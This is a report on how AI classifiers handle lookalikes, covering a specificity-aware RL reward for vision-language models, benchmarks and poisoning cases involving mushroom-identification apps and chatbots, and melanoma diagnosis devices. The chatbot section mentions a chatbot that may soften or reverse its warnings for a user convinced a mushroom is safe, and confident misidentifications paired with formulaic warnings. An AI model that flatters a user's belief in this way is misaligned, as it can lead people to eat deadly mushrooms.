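Vision-language models can answer at any level of specificity without a fixed tree of categories, but their answers are often very broad. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, found that Qwen2.5-VL's answers for cars and aircraft were correct but generic about three-quarters of the time. When the model answered each question 64 times, at least one answer was often correct and much more specific. Its usual answers seemed to leave out some of what it had learned.

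Their training method, SpeciaRL, therefore adjusts the reward to each picture. The model gives ten answers, and a second language model grades each one as wrong, an abstention, generic, less specific, specific or more specific than the true label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is at least as specific as the best correct answer among the ten, up to the level of the true label, and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" earns 1 if it is the best of the ten answers, but 0 if another answer correctly names the species.

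Angheben and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on other subjects.

| Answer | Flowers, food and pets: before | After | Cars and aircraft: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific or more specific | 39.5% | 69.0% | 4.0% | 26.2% |
| Less specific | 4.3% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 54.2% |
| Generic | 39.4% | 10.7% | 74.5% | 5.1% |
| Abstention | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
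| Wrong | 15.4% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 14.5% |

On flowers, food and pets, the model gave much more specific answers without making more errors. On the harder car and aircraft pictures, wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Rewarding only exact or more specific labels did worse, with 21.5% wrong answers on flowers, food and pets and 16.7% on cars and aircraft.

The reward has a serious flaw for deadly lookalikes. If the model names the right species in one of ten attempts, a cautious "I can't tell" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. Training could therefore encourage a model to guess between a coccora and a death cap, and abstentions did disappear in both tests. For comparison, Angheben and colleagues tried a simpler scheme with fixed partial rewards of 0.75 for less specific answers and 0.5 for generic ones. On flowers, food and pets, it produced 12.6% wrong answers instead of 15.2%,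 and 64.7% of its answers were still specific or more specific. A similar scheme would suit a mushroom identifier better, with a large penalty added for calling a deadly species edible.

### When the genus is no help

A broader label helps when everything under it calls for the same action. If a system cannot tell two edible species apart and neither has a deadly lookalike, a cook needs only the name of their group. Similarly, a system that cannot tell a death cap from a western destroying angel can answer "deadly amanita", which is enough for anyone deciding whether to eat it.

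The label "*Amanita*" is much less useful. The genus contains about 600 species, including many edible ones and some of the world's most poisonous mushrooms. If a mushroom has a 50% chance of being a coccora and a 50% chance of being a death cap, "*Amanita*" is certain to be correct, and Deng's method would reward the label for ruling out every other genus. But the chance that the mushroom is a death cap is still 50%.

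The label may even do harm, because someone who has eaten edible amanitas for years could take it as reassurance.

Developers can avoid this by grouping species by danger instead of ancestry. The top level would have groups such as "contains amatoxins" and "edible, with no known deadly lookalike", and a mushroom that could belong to either a safe or a deadly group would receive a warning instead of a genus name. Deng's method allows developers to choose different rewards, but it gives every wrong label a reward of zero, so it treats calling a death cap edible as no worse than calling an edible mushroom a death cap. A system for foragers would also need to penalize the first mistake more heavily.

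Medical tests can detect mushroom poisoning without identifying the species. In one of the California cases, a woman ate mushrooms from a bag she found on top of a garbage can. A laboratory found amatoxin in her urine, which confirmed the cause of her illness even though the mushrooms had not been identified.

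## Mushroom identification by apps and chatbots

Mushroom identification apps use classifiers trained on labelled photographs, while general chatbots use vision-language models. Foragers often give both a single picture taken from above, which leaves out the features most important for identifying several deadly species.

### Three deadly species and their doubles

A pale death cap can look like a field mushroom (*Agaricus campestris*), a wild relative of the cultivated button mushroom, when seen from above. The quickest check is the color of the gills on the underside. The death cap's are white and the field mushroom's are pinkish to brownish, according to the German news site tuenews (2026). The death cap also has a volva, which the field mushroom lacks. People and models are more likely to confuse a greenish death cap with a brittlegill (*Russula*), a genus that includes several edible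 species. Brittlegills have no volva or ring on the stem, and their stems snap like chalk, but a picture of the cap shows none of these features.

Like the death cap, the funeral bell (*Galerina marginata*) contains amatoxins. It is small and brown, grows on dead wood, and closely resembles the sheathed woodtuft (*Kuehneromyces mutabilis*), which people gather to eat. The best visible difference is on the stem below the ring, where the woodtuft has small dark scales and the funeral bell has pale, silky fibres. But the scales can wear off, and woodtufts grow in dense clusters whose caps hide the stems. Both species can grow on the same log, so a picker has to check every stem. In September 2026, heise online's *Pilze sammeln mit KI* warned that apps and chatbots sometimes give deadly advice about this pair.

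The fool's funnel (*Clitocybe rivulosa*) is a small whitish mushroom that grows in grass and contains muscarine. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva et al., 2026) reports that severe muscarine poisoning usually begins within 30 minutes to two hours and can be fatal because it narrows the airways and affects the heart. The fool's funnel resembles the edible miller (*Clitopilus prunulus*), which also has a pale cap and gills that run down the stem. The miller smells strongly of raw flour and leaves a pink spore print, while the fool's funnel leaves a white one. A photograph cannot record the smell. A young miller's gills are still whitish and turn pink only with age, so even a clear picture of the underside may not be enough to tell the two apart.

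### Tests of identification apps

The Victorian Poisons Information Centre in Australia had noticed more poisonings in which apps had identified poisonous mushrooms as edible. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson et al., 2023) therefore tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to the centre and the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria over two years. Three researchers tested each app independently.

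| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Each percentage is the share an app identified correctly. The most accurate app overall was not the best at recognizing death caps, and even the app that was best at recognizing them missed a third. These apps are several years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the photographs had an advantage over those in most test collections because they came from people who had a reason to ask about the mushroom.

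A 2026 study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. An Australian news report, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, gives the main results. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply for mushrooms that were partly hidden by undergrowth, poorly lit, cleaned for cooking, or still at the button stage.

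The best tool did much better than the apps in the Australian test, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different photographs and species. With about 100 photographs, an observed error rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 23%. The error rate also does not show how many mistakes were dangerous, since mistaking one edible bolete for another counts the same as mistaking a death cap for a field mushroom.

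The news report also describes a problem with how apps display results. The classifier produces a ranked list of probabilities, but the app shows the user a single name without indicating any uncertainty.

Most users can't correct the app from their own knowledge. In a German survey, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, laypeople recognized an average of 2 out of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36%. Seventy percent could not name five species of fungus from memory. An app that is right half the time may therefore identify far more species than its user can. This gap makes the app useful for learning about mushrooms, but it also makes the app's mistakes hard to notice.

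### FungiTastic and the cost of a dangerous mistake

Many recent tests use FungiTastic, a collection of about 615,000 photographs from 340,000 observations of 2,800 species. Czech computer-vision researchers built it from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a project in which volunteers submit finds and experts verify them, sometimes with DNA sequencing. Its labels are therefore more reliable than names volunteers agree on from pictures alone. FungiTastic also includes captions, microscope images and satellite images.

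The collection divides its photographs by year, with those up to 2021 for training, 2022 for validation and 2023 for testing. A random division could put similar finds from the same wood and week into both the training and test sets. Dividing by year is a fairer test of whether a classifier works in a new season, when the weather and mix of species may differ.

The FungiCLEF contests use Danish data of this kind to compare classifiers. In 2023, one of the contest's measures gave a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same photographs. One calls 5 poisonous mushrooms edible and 100 edible ones poisonous. The other calls 12 poisonous mushrooms edible and 10 edible ones poisonous. The first makes more mistakes, 105 compared with 22, but its total penalty is lower, 600 compared with 1,210.

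A classifier that called every mushroom poisonous would be useless to a forager, but its total penalty would be 800, lower than the second classifier's. Organizers therefore have to measure species accuracy as well. Under these penalties, answering "edible" has the lower expected penalty when the chance that a mushroom is poisonous is below 1/101, or about 1%. That threshold is ten times as high as the forager's, which is about 0.1%.

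The 2025 contest covered rare species with few training photographs, and scored a classifier by whether the correct species was among its first five guesses. That measure suits a mycologist who can check all five. For a photograph of a death cap, a list with an edible species first and the death cap fifth gets full marks, but it would be dangerous in an app that displays only the first guess.

### Chatbots that have to name a species

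In September 2026, the software company Quesma used FungiTastic to test the models behind popular chatbots, and published its code and every answer. It chose 55 species, mainly from Poland's official list of mushrooms that people may sell and a list of deadly species. The test used 1,040 photographs, 20 for most species. Each model had to return only the five most likely Latin names, so it could not add a warning. Quesma tested newer models in a follow-up.

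| Model | First guess correct | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 49% |

General ability did not predict the ranking well. Although GPT-6 Astra is much stronger at mathematics and puzzles, Gemini 3.8 Flash was well ahead of it and cost less than a quarter as much to run. GLM-5.3 Flash came fourth and cost 24 cents for the whole test. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so the ranking may have changed.

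Every model named the correct species more often in five guesses than in its first guess alone. An app could therefore warn the user whenever any of the five guesses is a dangerous species. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this rule would catch at least some of the poisonous mushrooms that the first guess misses. It would still fail when all five guesses for a poisonous mushroom were harmless species.

Most mistakes were harmless, such as mistaking one edible bolete for another. The table shows how often models identified four deadly species correctly and how often they mistook them for edible ones.

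| Deadly species | Correct | Called an edible species | Typical edible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle, American slippery jack |

The wrong answers for the funeral bell and the fool's funnel include the same lookalikes that confuse foragers. Accuracy alone would misrepresent the danger. Models recognized the edible hornbeam bolete only 9% of the time, but 73% of the answers named another edible mushroom. They recognized the fool's funnel much more often, yet almost half of their answers for it could have led to a poisoning.

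Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the leaders in the first round, called about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model, called over a third of them edible. Muse Spark 1.2 seemed safer only because it often declined to guess.

The danger of a model that calls 12% of poisonous mushrooms edible would depend on which mushrooms a forager finds. If the model also correctly identifies 95% of edible mushrooms, and the forager eats everything it calls edible, then about 1 in 785 mushrooms eaten will be poisonous where 1 in 100 of those found is poisonous, and about 1 in 72 where 1 in 10 is. The error rate can also be higher for difficult species, because the 12% average includes the fly agaric, whose red cap with white spots is easy to recognize. If half the pale mushrooms in a lawn are fool's funnels, and the model calls 49% of the fool's funnels edible, they would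 make up about a third of the harvest.

Telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark did not help. Range maps improved bird identification in RealBirdID, but most of the mushrooms in this test grow across much of Europe, so knowing the country rules out few lookalikes.

Probably no one could identify the mushrooms in some of these photographs. Quesma quotes an iNaturalist project on Californian fungi, which asks for at least three pictures of each find: the mushroom where it grows, its cap, and its stem and gills. A model given only one of these pictures may lack the feature needed to identify the species. The test doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the feature was visible and the model failed to use it.

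The labels themselves can be uncertain. The yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) appears both on Poland's list of mushrooms approved for sale and on the list of deadly species, because some countries consider it edible and others have recorded deaths. A model that classifies it as edible may agree with a national field guide.

### Chatbots that can answer freely

People rarely ask a chatbot for five Latin names. In its second test, Quesma used 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked the models what mushroom each one showed, with no limit on the answer. Most models named the correct species about as often as in the first test. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy changed the most, falling from 54% to 32%. The models could name only a genus or decline to choose, so lower accuracy on this test does not necessarily mean that a model was worse at recognizing mushrooms.

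| Model | Named the correct species | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
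| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

The models' responses included requests for another photograph, a picture of the underside, a spore print and a description of the habitat. For every model, requests for more evidence were more common when its answer was wrong, so its uncertainty was somewhat related to its mistakes. This is more encouraging than the bird results, where confidence hardly distinguished answerable from unanswerable photographs. But the two tests measure different things, because a model may give a wrong answer about a mushroom that an expert could identify from the same photograph.

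Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best model at naming mushrooms, but it was also the least likely to ask for more evidence when it was wrong, making no request in 19% of those cases. By a rough calculation that counts every answer without the correct species as wrong, about 14% of its answers were wrong when it did not ask for more evidence, compared with 59% when it did, so a forager could not treat the absence of a request as a sign of safety.

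GPT-6 Astra asks for more evidence in almost every case, so a request gives the user little information about the particular mushroom. By the same rough calculation, about 68% of all its answers were wrong, compared with about 71% of the answers that included a request. It made no request in only about 4% of answers (14 photographs), and all 14 of those answers were correct. That is too few to rely on, since a true error rate of up to 19% would be consistent with the same result.

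When someone is deciding whether to eat a mushroom, it is still better for the app or chatbot to ask for another photograph almost every time, because one is seldom enough and taking another takes little effort. The request is most useful when it names the feature that would separate the leading candidates, such as the colour of the gills or the base of the stem.

Warnings were nearly universal. Across 3,240 answers from nine models, Quesma found only one error without a warning, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a deadly brown roll-rim (*Paxillus involutus*) as a shiitake. The mushroom in the picture appeared to grow from soil, which was a reason to doubt the identification, but the answer dismissed this by saying that shiitakes sometimes seem to grow that way.

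An answer can include a standard warning and still give very poor advice. One of Quesma's selected examples shows a death cap from above. Eight of the nine answers identified it as a brittlegill, and only two mentioned the death cap. Four mentioned tasting a small piece as a way to identify brittlegills, and only three of those said to spit it out. That test is only for mushrooms already known to be brittlegills. All nine answers advised against eating the mushroom on the basis of the photograph, but a reader could follow that advice and still taste a death cap.

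Only one answer, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, put the death cap first. It listed the missing features, including the volva, the ring and the gill attachment, and told the user never to put an unverified wild mushroom in their mouth. This was the most careful answer about the death cap, but the same model also made the only unqualified error about another deadly mushroom. A developer could not have predicted either response from the model's average accuracy.

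### Poisonings after an AI identification

In the clearest cases, a named hospital or a news report describes a person who used an AI tool, ate the mushroom and became ill. Hunter (2024), writing in *The Washington Post*, mentions two US cases. An Oregon family went to hospital in 2015 after eating mushrooms that an app had indicated were safe, and an Ohio man became seriously ill in 2022 after an app misidentified poisonous mushrooms.

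In 2026, a couple from Wuhan, China, who said they had years of experience picking mushrooms, photographed some they had found and asked an AI tool whether they were poisonous. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金羊网, reports that the answer gave no warning of poison. The couple and their nine-year-old son all became ill, and the son needed intensive care at Zhongnan Hospital of Wuhan University.

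The boy's first blood tests showed only mild liver damage. His liver enzymes rose overnight from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level and eventually passed 100 times. Doctors filtered his blood and exchanged his plasma, and by the third day the levels had begun to fall. The hospital's head of paediatrics, Deng Youping, said the family had at first hoped for the best and not had him admitted.

Dimitrova and colleagues describe a long interval without symptoms in amatoxin poisoning, followed by vomiting and diarrhoea, then an apparent recovery while the liver damage worsens. Patients often fail to connect the first symptoms with a meal one or two days earlier, and they have even less reason to do so if they believe an app has ruled out a poisonous mushroom.

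The Wuhan parents used the tool as a second opinion, but their own opinion may have influenced its answer. A picker who believes that a mushroom is edible may say so in the question, and Yu and colleagues found that a misleading remark about a bird sharply lowered one model's accuracy. *AI时代的红利？* (2026), published on the Chinese site 3DM, also warns that a chatbot may soften or reverse its warnings for a user who seems convinced that a mushroom is safe. It offers no measurements, so how often this happens with mushrooms is unknown.

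OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* describes another Chinese case, in which a person used the chatbot Doubao to identify a wild mushroom. Doubao misidentified it but gave explicit warnings. The user apparently ate the mushroom anyway and developed acute kidney failure. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so its details may be unreliable.

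In September 2026, 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* described a man from Zhejiang province who also developed acute kidney failure, as well as muscle breakdown, after an AI tool told him that a mushroom was not poisonous. This may be the same person. If so, the two accounts differ on the most important fact, whether the answer contained a warning. They could both be partly true if the chatbot named an edible species and then advised against eating it.

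These reports show that people relied on an AI answer before they became ill. They don't include the photographs or complete conversations, so it is unclear whether the picture lacked the deciding feature or the model failed to use it. They also can't show how many people received a correct warning and threw a poisonous mushroom away, because those people don't appear in hospital records.

One such success did reach the news, although it concerned a crab. The same article from 千龙网 describes a woman in Hong Kong who found a small, unfamiliar crab in a cooked seafood dish. An AI tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the dish away. Her use of the tool was much safer than the Zhejiang man's, because if the answer was wrong, she lost only a meal.

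### Suspected links in France

In autumn 2026, French poison centres recorded a sharp rise in mushroom poisonings. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), an official information page, reports nearly 500 cases in September. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports that the total since the start of September had reached 700 by 21 October. The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October, up from 74 in October 2025.

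In November, French poisoning specialists warned that AI might be partly responsible for a surge in mushroom poisonings. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports this as a suspicion. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, blames recognition apps for the increase in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, but doesn't say how many patients had used one. Magali Labadie, the head of the Bordeaux centre, wants people to stop using these apps to check their harvest. The national food safety agency, Anses, advises against eating any mushroom identified with a smartphone app.

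That advice is sound whether or not apps caused the rise in poisonings. A good mushroom season brings out more foragers and more poisonous mushrooms, so poisonings could increase even if people identify mushrooms the same way as before. In an earlier season with 29 life-threatening cases and five deaths, Anses linked only a few of the misidentifications to an app. App use has probably grown since then, but that does not establish that it caused the rise in poisonings.

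Some poisonings happen without any attempt to identify the mushroom, as when a young child eats one. The Victorian Poisons Centre in Australia received more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half involved children under five.

To measure the effect of apps, poison centres would need to ask every patient how they identified the mushroom, and ask the same of foragers who did not become ill. Suppose 60 of the 211 patients in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, or 28%, had used an app. If 28% of all foragers in the region also used one, there would be no sign that apps increased the risk. If only 10% of foragers did, the odds of having used an app would be about 3.6 times as high among patients, a strong reason for concern. Even then, app users might be less experienced than other foragers, so researchers would have to compare people with similar experience.

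By July 2026, several local disease-control offices in China had warned people not to use AI to judge whether wild mushrooms are edible, according to 新浪网's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026). The warnings followed poisonings, but they too leave out the share of all cases that involved AI.

### A warning after a confident name

Suppose a chatbot identifies a mushroom as a shiitake, lists features as proof, and then advises the user not to eat it. The identification gives the user specific reasons to think the mushroom is edible, while the warning would be the same for any mushroom. A user who wants to eat the mushroom can easily treat the warning as a formality.

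A warning on every answer also cannot help users tell safe mushrooms from dangerous ones. If users always followed it, they would never eat a mushroom based on a photograph, which is the right outcome. Users who follow it only sometimes have to choose which mushrooms to risk eating, and they rely mainly on the name the chatbot gave. When 千龙网 showed several AI tools the same mushroom, one called it poisonous, another named only the genus and another described how to identify it, but all added a safety notice.

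Better accuracy might not reduce poisonings if it made people take warnings less seriously. Suppose a model labels 12% of poisonous mushrooms edible, and users ignore its warnings and eat 5% of those. If they eat none that it labels poisonous, they would eat 0.6% of the poisonous mushrooms they photograph. If a newer model mislabels only 4%, but its good record leads users to ignore its warnings and eat 20% of those, they would eat 0.8%. These percentages are invented, and Quesma's tests did not measure what people do after reading an answer. An experiment could show users different answers about the same mushroom and ask whether they would eat it.

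A warning would be more informative if it named the dangerous lookalike first. "This could be a fool's funnel, which can kill" gives a user more reason to stop than the name of an edible waxcap followed by general advice. One good answer in Quesma's examples listed the fool's funnel first, then two edible alternatives with the smell and spore colour that would distinguish them, and included advice to treat the mushrooms as poisonous. Another answer to the same picture identified a field mushroom and named amanitas as the possible danger. A user who then checked for a volva, which the fool's funnel also lacks, might have felt reassured to find none.

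Developers also have to consider the harm of alarming people unnecessarily. Hunter describes a forager who had identified his mushrooms correctly but began to feel ill after eating them, searched the internet and went to an emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a panic attack. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people made anxious by AI answers have overloaded the phone lines of French poison centres since the summer, with questions such as whether it is dangerous to eat mouldy food. The centres treat mushroom poisoning as an emergency, but a caller who has eaten a death cap may have to wait behind people who have eaten nothing harmful.

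## Telling melanoma from harmless skin lesions

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin cells that make pigment. Surgeons can usually cure it while it is thin, but it becomes more likely to spread as it thickens. A doctor who suspects melanoma can remove some or all of the lesion and send it to a pathologist, who examines the cells under a microscope. Because this test is available, skin-cancer systems can flag lesions that have only a very small chance of being cancer. But pathologists often disagree about the lesions that are hardest to classify.

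### Moles, keratoses and melanomas without pigment

Moles are the most familiar lookalikes of melanoma. They are harmless growths of the same pigment cells, and atypical moles can have the uneven colour and ragged edge of a melanoma. Seborrhoeic keratoses, waxy growths that become common with age, come from other skin cells but can be just as dark and irregular. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), a copy of a decision summary by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a trial in which family doctors selected lesions they thought might be cancer. Moles and seborrhoeic keratoses made up 73% of the lesions that turned out to be harmless.

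Some melanomas look harmless. Those without pigment are pink or skin-coloured and can resemble a wart or an irritated spot, while very early ones may be small, even and round. The common ABCD checklist (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter) can therefore miss a small melanoma and flag a large but harmless keratosis.

Dermoscopy shows features that an ordinary photograph doesn't. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with lighting that reduces glare from the skin's surface, so a doctor can see patterns of pigment and blood vessels underneath. Small cysts suggest a seborrhoeic keratosis, for example, and blood vessels may be the main clue to a melanoma without pigment.

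Sensitivity is the share of dangerous lesions that doctors or devices flag, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that they clear. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* cites a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80% for skin cancer when doctors examine patients in person with dermoscopy. Melanoma alone seems harder to detect. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a review of studies that enrolled patients before their diagnosis was known, puts dermatologists' pooled sensitivity at 78.6% and their specificity at 75.3%. Sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%.

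### Pathologists who read the same slide

In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 US pathologists to read slides from 240 biopsies of moles, melanomas and lesions in between. Between 36 and 39 pathologists read each slide independently. At least eight months later, 118 of the 187 read their slides again, without knowing the cases were the same.

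The pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms for each slide. Elmore and colleagues sorted these terms into five classes by the treatment they call for, and compared the readings with the consensus of three experienced specialists.

| Class | Same pathologist agreed on second reading | Another pathologist agreed | Pathologists agreed with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
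| II: moderately atypical mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

The first two percentage columns group slides by a pathologist's first reading, and the last column groups them by the panel's diagnosis. Class III includes melanoma in situ, which is melanoma that has not grown beyond the top layer of skin.

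Some of these disagreements are between neighbouring classes that are treated similarly. But the published counts imply that two pathologists disagreed 17% of the time on whether a slide showed invasive melanoma at all, and that a pathologist reading the same slide twice gave a different answer 12% of the time.

The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so they adjusted their results for the mix of biopsies in ordinary practice. They estimate that the panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses and judge 8% too severe and 9% too mild. It would move 16% of the patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma to one of the two mildest classes. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and couldn't order extra tests or consult a colleague, so routine diagnosis may be more reliable.

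Even leading specialists disagree about early melanomas. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. They all agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that they classified as non-invasive melanoma. Fewer than five experts agreed on 33% of the invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, compared with only 3% of those over 4 mm.

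### What uncertain labels do to measured accuracy

Borderline melanomas have no equivalent of the DNA test that can establish a mushroom's species regardless of how people identified it from a photograph. The patient needs to know whether the lesion would have spread, but removing it makes that impossible to observe.

This limits what a measured accuracy can mean. The German panel disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists on 14.9% of lesions, so a model that always agreed with the panel would score only 85.1% against the hospitals' labels. Sensitivity can mislead in the same way. A model that flagged exactly the lesions Elmore's panel would put in class III or above would appear to miss 16% of invasive melanomas when scored against ordinary pathologists' diagnoses. Conversely, a model with a very high score may have learned the habits of the laboratory that labelled its training images.

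Those habits can also change. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which readers re-examined lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier, without seeing the original diagnoses. They classified as melanomas about a third of the lesions first diagnosed as atypical moles. A training set that combines old and new diagnoses may therefore give the same kind of lesion different labels.

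Developers can reduce the problem by training on soft labels from several pathologists. If five of eight experts diagnose melanoma, a label of 62.5% is more informative than "melanoma". Better routine diagnosis may also help. One of the German hospitals always used special stains on atypical moles and melanomas and required a second reader for melanoma. The panel disagreed with 5.7% of that hospital's diagnoses, compared with 17.5 to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases. The hospital also examined many ambiguous lesions with a laser microscope before surgery, so it is unclear which measure explains the lower rate.

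### DermaSensor and its low threshold

In January 2024, the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device, to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. It is for patients aged 40 and over whose doctor already considers a lesion suspicious. The device shines white light into the skin and measures how much returns at different wavelengths, so it uses features that a photograph does not record. It displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives a score from 1 to 10 with the second result.

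In the main trial, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 people with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors biopsied every lesion and treated the patients without seeing the device's results. Pathologists classified 224 of the lesions as high-risk, which included melanoma, highly atypical moles and the two most common skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma.

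The device flagged 95.5% of the high-risk lesions, compared with 83.0% for the doctors, but it cleared only 20.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 54.2% for the doctors. Among 1,000 lesions, 142 of them high-risk, the device would flag 136 high-risk lesions and 680 harmless ones, while the doctors would flag 118 and 393. The device would therefore find about 18 more high-risk lesions but also raise 287 more false alarms.

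The FDA accepted this low specificity because missing a cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, and because a doctor considers the device's result alongside other evidence. In one test with images of 50 lesions, doctors' sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% when they saw the device's result, and their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%.

The combined sensitivity hides a weaker result for melanoma itself. The device flagged 98% of each of the two commoner cancers but only 24 of 29 melanomas, or 83%. Since it also flagged 79% of harmless lesions, it hardly distinguished melanomas from them. In 1,000 patients with one lesion each and the trial's melanoma rate of 1.8%, it would produce these results:

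| | Melanoma | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| "Investigate Further" | 15 | 801 |
| "Monitor" | 3 | 181 |

Of the lesions marked "Monitor" in the trial, 1.7% were melanomas, almost the same as the share among all lesions. Based on this trial, a "Monitor" result gives a doctor little reassurance about melanoma. The device may be better than this suggests, because the trial included only 29 melanomas and its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from 64% to 94%. But in a smaller study of 64 lesions, negative results were also less consistent than positive ones, with agreement between two scans of 46% compared with 95%.

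Specificity also depends on which harmless lesions doctors select. While developing DermaSensor, the company measured a specificity of 20.6% on lesions that doctors had biopsied and 33.0% on lesions they had chosen for the study but not biopsied. A test set with few lookalikes can therefore make a device seem better at recognizing harmless lesions.

A newer FDA rule addresses this, but it covers devices for skin-cancer specialists, not DermaSensor. Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, or a clinical reason for accepting less. Manufacturers must also justify their specificity, how they established the correct diagnoses, and the number and range of "mimic lesions" in their tests.

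### DERM in the National Health Service

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, classifies skin lesions from pictures taken with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. Hospitals use it after a GP urgently refers a patient with suspected skin cancer. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. Otherwise, a dermatologist examines the images. When a lesion has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most dangerous of them, so an image that could show either a mole or a melanoma goes to a dermatologist.

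The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, assessed the system in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. The table applies the results of two studies to 1,000 lesions at that rate, 60 of them cancers.

| Study and assessor | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Harmless lesions flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
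|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005: DERM | 56 | 4 | 251 | 689 |
| DERM-005: dermatologist viewing images | 58 | 2 | 264 | 676 |
| DERM-003: DERM | 58 | 2 | 517 | 423 |
| DERM-003: dermatologist in person | 56 | 4 | 212 | 728 |

DERM missed few cancers in both studies, and neither showed a clear difference in sensitivity between DERM and dermatologists. The results differ on how much work it saves, with a specificity of 73% in one study and 45% in the other. The company assumes 42% in its own economic model. DERM-003 used a single dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for lesions that weren't biopsied, so errors in that opinion could affect the results.

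For melanoma alone, the company reports that DERM has a sensitivity of 95% in routine use. If 1% of patients had melanoma, DERM would wrongly clear about one melanoma in every 2,000 patients. The company's data cover 85,955 lesions, but sensitivity could be calculated for only the 27,747 that had outcomes and were assessed by a recent version of the software.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the AI system DERM through its first three months at a hospital in North West England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. DERM's positive results were right 46.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists'. The study checked both against pathologists' diagnoses, so it may not count cancers in lesions that nobody biopsied.

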